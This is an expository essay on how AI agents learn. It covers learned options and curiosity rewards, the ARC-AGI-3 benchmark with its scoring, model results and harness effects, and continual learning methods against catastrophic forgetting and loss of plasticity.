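Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent uses the average.

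*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that ordinary RL methods still work when an agent's choices include options, and that experience from one option can improve others. For example, if a robot opens a door on its way to the bedroom, it can use that step to improve an option for airing the flat.

Programmers can write options by hand, but a general agent would have to find its own. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) developed a method that learns the options' policies and stopping rules together with the policy that chooses between them, using only the reward for the main task, without separate sub-goals. They also observe that earlier methods were slow when an agent learned a single task, because most of the benefit of options came from reusing them in similar tasks. But options learned from one task's reward may not be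 the ones the agent needs later.

Sutton's OaK proposal, short for "Options and Knowledge", addresses this by having the agent set its own sub-problems. The agent would repeat these steps throughout its life:

1. It constructs features that describe its experience, such as "the door is open".
2. It picks a promising feature and sets itself the problem of bringing it about without giving up too much of its ordinary reward.
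3. It learns an option that solves this problem.
4. It learns a model of what the option does.
5. It plans with its option models, and keeps the features that turn out to be useful.

The agent could then use the resulting options to build further ones. Over time its world model would describe larger and larger courses of action, and no person would have to decide which were worth learning. Sutton presented OaK in 2025 as a vision for research. It requires networks that can keep learning without losing earlier skills, which is still unsolved.

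Language-model agents have parts of this. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, writes small programs for tasks such as making a tool and saves them in a library to reuse. These programs resemble options. But *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager has no component that predicts how the environment will respond and checks those predictions. So it collects skills without learning tested models of what they do, and relies on the language model's general knowledge to judge which skill will help.

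Amayuelas and colleagues also accept that agents for scientific research, such as AlphaEvolve, generate sub-goals within a task, but people define the problem and the measure of success. Present agents can therefore break a given task into parts, though often unreliably over long tasks. OaK requires agents to practise sub-problems because the solutions might be useful later, and present agents seldom do this.

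### Curiosity and the television that shows random pictures

Frostbite gives points for every ice floe. Lake and colleagues note that, without those points, DQN would have had to act at random until it happened to complete an igloo. Most environments reward progress less often than Frostbite does. Curiosity can add the missing rewards by rewarding an agent for discovering something, even if the discovery has no immediate use.

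In the early 1990s Schmidhuber, who had recently proposed the learned world model described earlier, suggested rewarding an agent for being wrong:

curiosity reward = difference between what the agent predicted and what it observed.

An agent with this reward looks for situations that its world model predicts badly. As it gathers experience there, its predictions improve, the reward fades and it moves on.

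The method fails when something is unpredictable by nature. Suppose the robot's flat contains a panel of unlabelled light switches and a television that shows one of ten pictures at random at each step. The robot earns one point of curiosity reward for every wrong prediction. It can learn what the switches do, but even its best guess about the television will be wrong 90% of the time.

| Attempts at each so far | Wrong predictions, switches | Wrong predictions, television | Improvement, switches | Improvement, television |
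|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | – | – |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 30 points | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 90% | 30 points | 0 |
| 30 | 0% | 90% | 20 points | 0 |
| 40 | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for its prediction errors will watch the television forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, which is the fall in the error rather than the error itself. The robot would then study the switches until it understood them and ignore the television throughout. Infants seem to do something similar. Dupoux and colleagues cite experiments in which infants paid most attention to sequences of medium complexity, which offer more to learn than very simple or very complicated ones.

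Learning progress is harder to measure than error because the agent has to compare its predictions over time. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system in which a language model keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment in plain language and revises them after each round of observations. Rewarding prediction error worked best in that system. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because the estimates of progress were poor. Another system, SENSEI, seeks out situations where its world model is uncertain because it lacks data. More experience reduces that kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't help an agent predict a television that shows random images.

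### Do language-model agents investigate?

Amayuelas and colleagues set out conditions that an agent must meet to count as curious:

- it predicts how the environment will respond to its actions;
- its predictions improve because of what it has just observed;
- it chooses actions because it expects to learn from them;
- it keeps what it learned after the observations have left its context window.

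If nobody has told the agent what to study, it must also choose its own questions. For example, a curious agent that has thought up many hypotheses about a new material would work out what each one predicts for each possible experiment. It would then run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, instead of testing them in any order.

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current language-model agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. Developers often ask a model for many varied answers and call this exploration, but variety in a model's own output provides no information about the environment. In-context learning comes closer, because a model's predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context window. They grant that it can meet the first two conditions but argue that it doesn't meet the others, because the agent chooses its actions to complete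 a task and loses the improvement once the observations leave the window.

This conclusion is stronger than their evidence. It also relies on a standard that comes from Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors. They judge systems by their published designs, and accept that when the relevant computation may happen inside a network, they can say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. A leading model that reasons at length before it acts might well compare several experiments and pick the most informative. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a fair test, in which a researcher offers an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the one that would teach it more. They have not run it on current models.

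There is direct evidence that some agents overlook useful discoveries. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, for instance as a script or a documented command, without mentioning it in the instructions. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b found the documentation for the solution in 97.54% of runs but used the solution in only 0.53%.

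Gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model from 2025 and much weaker than today's leading models, so the figure shouldn't be generalised to them. An agent might also have grounds to distrust a ready-made answer. Still, the researchers found that agents investigated more when they had suitable tools, more room to reason and a prompt that encouraged exploration. The settings that made them investigate most also improved their results on the original benchmarks. So at least part of the weakness comes from how developers set up their agents, and fixing that part doesn't require a new kind of network.

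### Knowing when to look, act or ask

A person also has to decide which of these abilities to use. A toddler with a new toy may experiment with it, watch another child or ask an adult. Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into System A, which learns by observation, and System B, which learns by acting. They propose a System M that would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and switch between the two. They argue that in current AI, human engineers do this job, deciding when a model trains on text and when it practises tasks.

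The same gap appears in surveys of what agents lack. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) sorts published weaknesses into five groups: keeping track of a changing state, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning. The groups overlap, since an agent that loses track of the state will also struggle to pursue a goal. The survey draws on tests of models from several generations, so it is more useful as a list of what to test than as a description of the best current agents.

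Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe how such tests could work. To test whether an agent adapts, a researcher can insert different kinds of error into its tools' output and check whether it changes its strategy or repeats the same command. To test self-monitoring, the researcher can include tasks that have no solution. Upreti and colleagues consider self-monitoring the part that current agent designs usually lack, but they have not yet published measurements of their own. They cite MIRROR, a study of sixteen models from eight developers, which found that models often had some information about their own reliability but failed to use it when choosing what to do, so an agent can be uncertain about a fact and still not look it up.

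### Experience or human text?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that agents must get most of their knowledge by acting. They say that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies anyway. If people reward an agent's actions based on how good they look before the results are known, the agent also can't discover a strategy whose value those people don't recognise. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions has neither problem, and the experience it gathers becomes more valuable as the agent improves.

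Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form that a program can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach to everyday life. A health assistant, for example, would follow one person for months or years. Its reward would combine measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the person's feedback would adjust how much each one counts. The assistant would also learn a world model that predicts how the person will respond to a recommendation, and would correct the model whenever a prediction is wrong.

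AlphaProof could check millions of proofs, but a change of exercise routine may take weeks to affect a user's heart rate, and many other things affect it too. An assistant that learned as slowly as DQN would need more time than its user has. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time and may slow AI's progress. Their plan therefore depends on agents that can learn from little data or pool experience from many users.

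Defenders of pretraining reply that human text already gives models much of what people get from core knowledge, sub-goals and curiosity. Manuals and recipes show how people divide thousands of tasks into steps and which actions are worth trying, so a model trained on them has less need to explore. Silver and Sutton accept part of this argument. They write that knowledge from human data reduced the need for exploration, and that earlier RL agents mastered simulations but never progressed to open-ended problems, whereas models trained on human text achieved great breadth. AlphaProof also began with human proofs.

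Lake and colleagues' argument about Frostbite also supports the defenders. If a learner needs rich prior knowledge but it doesn't matter where that knowledge came from, then pretraining could do for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this view, since RL in almost any domain improved performance in the subjects that pretraining had probably covered well. Transformer adds that making models larger still works and that there is little hard evidence that it will soon stop working.

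But an agent can't learn from text how a company's private software behaves or what is behind a particular door. Dupoux and colleagues point out that a learner that only observes struggles to distinguish causes from correlations. The robot in the flat, for example, has to disconnect the lamp to find out whether it controls the bedroom door. Inherited knowledge can also be wrong. Silver and Sutton remark that an agent trained on the writings of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that people moved beyond those terms only by making new observations.

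The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Developers already combine pretraining with RL on tasks that a program can check, and Silver and Sutton regard this as an early form of learning from experience. The two sides disagree about how much an agent still has to learn after training. If pretrained knowledge lets an agent work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment in about as many actions as a person needs, then text has supplied most of these tools. If the agent needs thousands of attempts, Silver and Sutton are right that the field lost something important when it turned to human data.

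## Can agents work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this fairly directly. It puts an agent into a game without instructions and counts how many actions it needs to win. In March the best AI models scored less than 1%. In September one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so researchers now argue mostly about how much the harness contributes and how closely the games resemble other environments.

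### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games made by the foundation's own studio. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. An AI model receives the grid as text, with a prompt to win the game but no explanation of how the game works or what counts as winning. The robot in the flat would be in a similar position if its buttons had no labels and nobody had mentioned the cup.

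The designers assumed only the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, which is an understanding that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals, plus a little geometry and physics. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of language and culture would help little. They also checked whether the games were too similar to one another. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

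Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules that the player should have learned by then. Twenty-five games are public. The other 110 are private, harder and mostly based on different rules, so developers can't easily prepare a model by training it on the public ones. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set.

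### How the score compares an agent with people

An agent gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level the first time they saw it. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between them. The score squares the ratio of the baseline to the agent's action count, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops an agent that uses more than five times the baseline.

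Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent plays such a game as follows:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1 | 115 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 4 | 64 |
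| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 454, and 454/15 gives a score of 30.3% for the game. A further rule limits the score to the weight of the completed levels, here 10/15 or 66.7%, but this agent is well below that limit. It completed four of the five levels and got less than a third of the credit, mainly because it was slow on level 4 and never finished level 5. The benchmark score is the average over all games. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132% on level 1, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

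These rules have changed slightly since the launch. The Decoder reported that agents originally got no bonus for being faster than the human baseline. The baseline was also stricter then, because it came from the second-best player instead of the median one. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### Why people score both 100% and 48%

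ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives people a score of 100% and the leading AI models 0.26%. The 100% means that some people can solve each game without training, not that a typical person can. ARC Prize gave each game to about ten members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, allowed each person one attempt, and kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

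People solved every level in only 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) in the published records for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. People who gave up lost credit for the last levels, which have the largest weights, and those who finished slowly lost credit because of the square in the scoring formula.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from these records that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. An agent with the same score would be about as good as an average person at learning these games. A score of 100% is a much higher standard, since an agent must finish every game and be about as efficient as the median successful player throughout. The average person would probably score lower on the private games, which are harder.

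The models available at launch scored far below either figure. On the semi-private set, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

### Correct observations and false theories

The next models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. To find out why, the foundation's staff studied 160 replays and the models' written reasoning for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

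Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule it could use. In the game cd82, the player must reproduce a target picture by turning a container and then dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by its sixth, it had observed another key apply the paint. It never connected the two, and it scored 0%. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

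Models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand or as Flood-It, a game about filling areas with colour. It took ls20, which is about key combinations, for Breakout. Each time, it wasted actions on tests that would have made sense only in the familiar game. The models' training had given them an inductive bias that was wrong for these games, which weakens the view that pretraining can replace human core knowledge.

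Sometimes a model won a level on a false theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The level was forgiving enough for this not to matter. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus carried on clicking each target to "fill" it and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, a little over half of what the first of its seven levels is worth. (People found ka59 hard too. Three of the ten testers didn't complete the first level, and only three finished the game.)

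The two models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the ordinary tests, so the foundation ran it again in a mode that prompted it to explain its reasoning. The prompting may have changed how the model played, which weakens this evidence.

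### How much the harness let agents remember

The harness may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's indecision. For official scores, the foundation uses a simple harness, with the same prompt for every model and no tools, because a more elaborate one could contain its builders' knowledge of the games. To illustrate this risk, the foundation published a harness that gets 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves.

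It also hired researchers to build general harnesses while they had access to only three of the public games. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, compared with 0% without it. On the game bp35, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can read the grids well enough, since the same model could play tr87 once it had a better strategy for handling its records. This seems right, at least for that game. The paper also concludes that harnesses built for known games don't help with unknown ones. The example supports this less well, because tr87 wasn't among the three games the paper lists as available to the researchers (ls20, ft09 and vc33), although The Decoder describes it as a known environment. If the list is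 complete, the Duke harness helped with one new game but failed on another.

OpenAI examined the question in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test, though it had finished the much longer game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found that two features of the official harness made learning difficult.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each move. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and inferences behind them. It had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames, and some replays run to several hundred frames.

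OpenAI changed both features. With *retained reasoning*, the model's private reasoning stays in the record. With *compaction*, the software summarises a record that has grown too long, and the model continues from the summary. Together, the two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to about a sixth. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

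OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result and obtained it on the public games, which the foundation doesn't accept for official scores. But neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, so they are quite different from a strategy written for a particular puzzle. They also make the comparison with people fairer, because people remember their reasons from one move to the next.

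The finding suggests another explanation for GPT-5.5's behaviour in ar25. A model that has to interpret the game from scratch at every turn will probably have trouble sticking to a theory. This explanation fits Opus 4.7's mistakes in ka59 less well, because there the model kept a false theory from one level to the next.

Results from the foundation's public competition also suggest that general improvements help more than specialised tools. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose entry lets a small open model write and run Python code as it plays. The team found that its hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, and attributed its gains to better base models and to giving the model an image of the game as well as text. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

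### GPT-6 Astra's results

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods of managing the context window, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private set:

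| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models, and even that score is more than a hundred times Opus 4.6's 0.50%. But the Provider Adapter score is more relevant to whether an agent can learn unfamiliar games, since agents in real use normally keep their reasoning.

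The effort setting hardly mattered when Astra kept its reasoning, but it made a large difference with the Standard harness. However, Astra did better in that harness with no private reasoning than with a little. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness preserves.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's 99.9% depended on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use, and that its record scores owe much to optimised prompts. Rivals' lack of access to the harness is a good reason not to rank Astra against other models by that score. The criticism about prompts doesn't fit this result very well, because the Provider Adapter harness, as the foundation describes it, changes what the model remembers and gives it no advice on how to play.

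### A world model in shorthand

Astra's notes are unusually direct evidence of how it represented the games. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and which way the player is facing. In another, it listed which cell to click to rotate a mechanism and which to click to change its length. It then wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts.

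The first note describes a state, and the list of controls describes what the actions do. Astra made up this shorthand while playing, so it had built at least a partial world model of a game it hadn't seen. The foundation had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

Still, a model's notes don't prove that it chose its moves because of them. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and its moves changed. A similar test would be to change a position or rule in Astra's notes and see whether it played differently, but the foundation describes no such experiment.

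The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way. It then added programs for combat, for modelling the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what it observed. This appears to meet two of the conditions that Amayuelas and colleagues set for a curious agent, since Astra predicted how the game would respond and improved its model as it observed more. Human testers had no programming tools or notepad, so Astra's results in PRO-LONG aren't comparable with theirs.

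### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had expected agents to need many more actions than people even on levels they completed.

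Astra needed very little new experience in these games because it could draw on what it had already learned. Silver and Sutton's argument for learning mainly from experience would be stronger if Astra had needed thousands of attempts. But the result doesn't show that learning from human text was enough, because developers also train such models with reinforcement learning.

The score also counts only actions, not the reasoning between them, which was expensive for Astra. The run that produced these action counts cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Counting only moves favours an agent that reasons at length to save a few. That trade is reasonable where mistakes have serious consequences, as they do for a robot, but saving moves matters less in a program that can easily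 restart.

### How far the games resemble other environments

A high score might reflect practice with many similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier sets of static puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number codes for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned those codes. Private games with new rules prevent a model from memorising solutions, but they don't rule out extensive training on other small grid games. If Astra had such training, its results would still show that it can learn a new game of this kind quickly, but they would be weaker evidence about other kinds of environment.

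The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. It points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, with a narrow format and fixed goals.

Determinism makes a world model much easier to learn. If an action always has the same effect in the same state, one trial is enough to discover that effect. The robot's sticking door opens 70% of the time, so even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate. In a deterministic game, a failed prediction also means that the model is wrong, whereas with the door it may be due to chance.

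A closed-ended game also has a winning condition, and the program signals when the player has met it. Easy levels come first, and the designers have confirmed that a person can finish the game within about 20 minutes. An agent in an office can't assume any of this. It may have to find out whether its task is possible, or whether the person who set it would consider the result a success.

Some informal evidence comes from a game that, unlike the foundation's games, involves chance. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. But the effects of the cards are written on them, and the game is a sequel to a well-known one, so the model had much less to discover than in the foundation's games.

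Working out what a game requires is also different from working out what a person wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at understanding what its user wants it to do. This is one commentator's judgment, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. The launch charts he lists don't include ARC-AGI-3, so they don't show whether the new model improved on the 62.7%.

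Agents have also begun to pass on what they learn about the public games. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels, and that a second agent, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42% using manuals from the first. These are the company's own figures. They suggest that one model can write down its knowledge of a game in a form another can use, but because the second agent had instructions, it no longer had to work out an unfamiliar environment.

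The foundation is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already associate the name ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation. Such a test would have to judge results when nobody knows the best answer in advance, so counting the actions taken to reach a fixed goal would no longer be enough.

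### Testing the model instead of the win

ARC-AGI-3 rewards an agent for winning, and Opus 4.7's first level in ka59 shows that an agent can win with a false model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure that separates learning from scoring. The agent first explores an environment without any reward or goal, then takes a test in a related environment. It doesn't know while exploring what the test will be.

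Warrier and colleagues applied the procedure in AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. In some tasks, the agent must fill in hidden parts of a sequence of frames. In others, it must plan how to reach a given outcome or notice that one of the world's rules has changed. An agent could use a good world model for all of these tasks, but it would fail most of them if it had learned only a winning sequence of moves.

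In a test of 517 people and three leading models of the time, the people did better. More computation helped the models in some worlds but not in others. That comparison is about a year older than Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 results show how much models have improved since, but the two benchmarks measure different things. Astra's notes were good enough to win games efficiently, and a test like the earlier one could show whether those notes would also help Astra notice a changed rule or pursue a different goal in the same game.

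## Why do agents not retain what they learn in use?

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people need, but playing doesn't change its weights. If the harness deletes its notes afterwards, Astra has to work out the game again the next time. People usually remember something about a game after playing it once, even without taking notes.

Continual learning means learning new things over a long period of use without losing earlier knowledge. An agent can store new knowledge in its weights or in files outside the model. Current products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork use files, partly because changes to the weights can damage what a model already knows.

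### Why developers fix the weights

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of training a deployed model on its own experience. The training takes a lot of computation and can weaken the model's general abilities, and developers have no reliable way to undo a bad update. It can also turn a user's passing remark or one of the model's own mistakes into a lasting habit.

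Developers also usually serve the same weights to all customers. If the weights changed with every conversation, one customer's private information might turn up in another's answers, and the model in use would no longer be the one that passed the developer's safety tests. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) cites the TRACE benchmark, where training language models on a series of new tasks weakened both their safety behaviour and their general ability.

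When an agent's weights are fixed, what it learns exists only in its context window unless the harness saves it elsewhere. Suppose a coding agent spends an hour finding out that a company's tests fail unless a certain program is already running. When the session ends, the harness clears the window, and the next session starts with the same weights and no record of that fact or of the failed attempts that ruled out other explanations. Some of this can be lost before the session ends, because compaction, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, replaces earlier context with a summary that may leave it out.

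### Catastrophic forgetting with two weights

The damage that new training can do is easiest to see in a very small network. Take a single unit with two inputs and two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

At each training step, each weight changes by

½ × (target − output) × its input.

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Both weights start at zero, so the output is 0 and the error is 2. Each weight therefore rises to 1, and the output becomes 2, which matches the target.

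Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. With the weights (1, 1), the output is 1. Each training step halves w₁, to 0.5, then 0.25, and eventually almost to zero. The other weight stays at 1 because its input is 0. With the final weights of about (0, 1), the unit solves Task B, but its output on Task A is now about 1 instead of 2.

The unit could do both tasks with the weights (0, 2). But only training on Task A would raise w₂ to 2, and Task A is no longer in the training data. The loss of earlier skills during later training is called catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989.

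Language models with billions of parameters also forget. According to a survey by Hou and colleagues, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned such models on a series of instruction tasks and found losses in domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The losses grew with model size between one and seven billion parameters. Some of this forgetting may be less serious than it looks. The survey also cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that models sometimes kept the underlying knowledge but stopped applying it to the old task, and that the models could recover the skill.

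Hou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's examples, which agrees with Huan and colleagues' experiment on mathematics training.

### Four remedies and their costs

Researchers have developed several ways to train a network on new tasks without losing old ones. The two-weight unit shows how they differ.

| Method | Final weights | Task A (target 2) | Task B (target 0) |
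|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Replay of old examples | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Updates that leave old answers alone | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Separate weights for each task | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training. If the unit alternates between one step on Task B and one on Task A, its weights are about (0.06, 1.94) after ten rounds and continue towards (0, 2). Replay also works on real language models. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues further trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on large new bodies of text, and including a small share of the original data prevented nearly all the damage, provided they also adjusted the size of the training steps. But replay requires keeping the old data and processing it again. A company that adapts another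 developer's model usually doesn't have the original data, and customers may not allow an agent's developer to store records of their work.

A *penalty for changing important weights* needs no old examples. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and trains the network to minimise

error on the new task + λ × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²],

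where λ sets the strength of the protection. Both of the unit's weights are equally important to Task A. If the importance and λ are both 1, and the error is the squared difference from the target, the unit settles at (0.5, 1) and is wrong on both tasks. A larger λ makes it better at Task A and worse at Task B. It never finds (0, 2), because the penalty resists a change in either weight, although Task A depends only on their sum.

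*Orthogonal gradient descent* avoids this problem by removing the part of each update that would change an old answer. To keep the sum at 2, w₂ has to rise by as much as w₁ falls, which takes the weights straight to (0, 2). After that, the unit can't learn any task that requires different weights, because any change would make its answer to A or B wrong. A large network can change in far more directions, but each task it has to preserve rules some of them out.

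*Adding modules* means freezing the old weights and training new ones for each new task. This prevents forgetting, but the network grows with every task, and the system has to choose the right module each time. Completely separate modules also prevent transfer, because what one module learns can't be used by another.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks made from the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs). The networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks. This loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, because it would be a problem even for a user who no longer needed the old skills.

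One way a neural network can lose capacity to learn new things is for many of its units to get stuck at zero. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training pushes the unit's weights so far that this sum is negative for every input, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so ordinary training never changes them again.

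Dohare and colleagues found loss of plasticity in many network designs and with many training methods. Penalising large weights reduced the loss of plasticity considerably, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. They also developed *continual backpropagation*, which restarts a small fraction of the least-used units after each example and seemed to preserve plasticity indefinitely. But restarting a unit deletes what it had learned, so the method could erase a skill that the network rarely needs.

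The two-weight unit can't illustrate this failure. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that purely linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs, don't lose plasticity. But such networks can represent only linear relationships, so they are too limited for most purposes. The paper hypothesises that a continual learner needs enough nonlinearity to represent complicated patterns, but not so much that it stops learning.

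Agents with fixed weights avoid loss of plasticity because they aren't training. The problem arises in networks that must learn throughout their lives, as required by the OaK proposal from Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors. The experiments used much smaller networks than today's leading models, so they don't show how soon a leading model would lose plasticity.

### Changing the weights during use

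Some methods update the weights after deployment despite these risks. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the material it is working with. For example, it might practise predicting the text of a long manual before answering questions about it. This counts as continual learning only if the changes to the weights last. If the harness discards them afterwards, the training improves only those answers and the agent retains nothing.

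"Self-Adapting Language Models", a 2025 paper from MIT, presents SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes down what follows from it and trains on the result. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers after this training. In the paper's experiments, a series of these updates still caused the model to forget earlier material.

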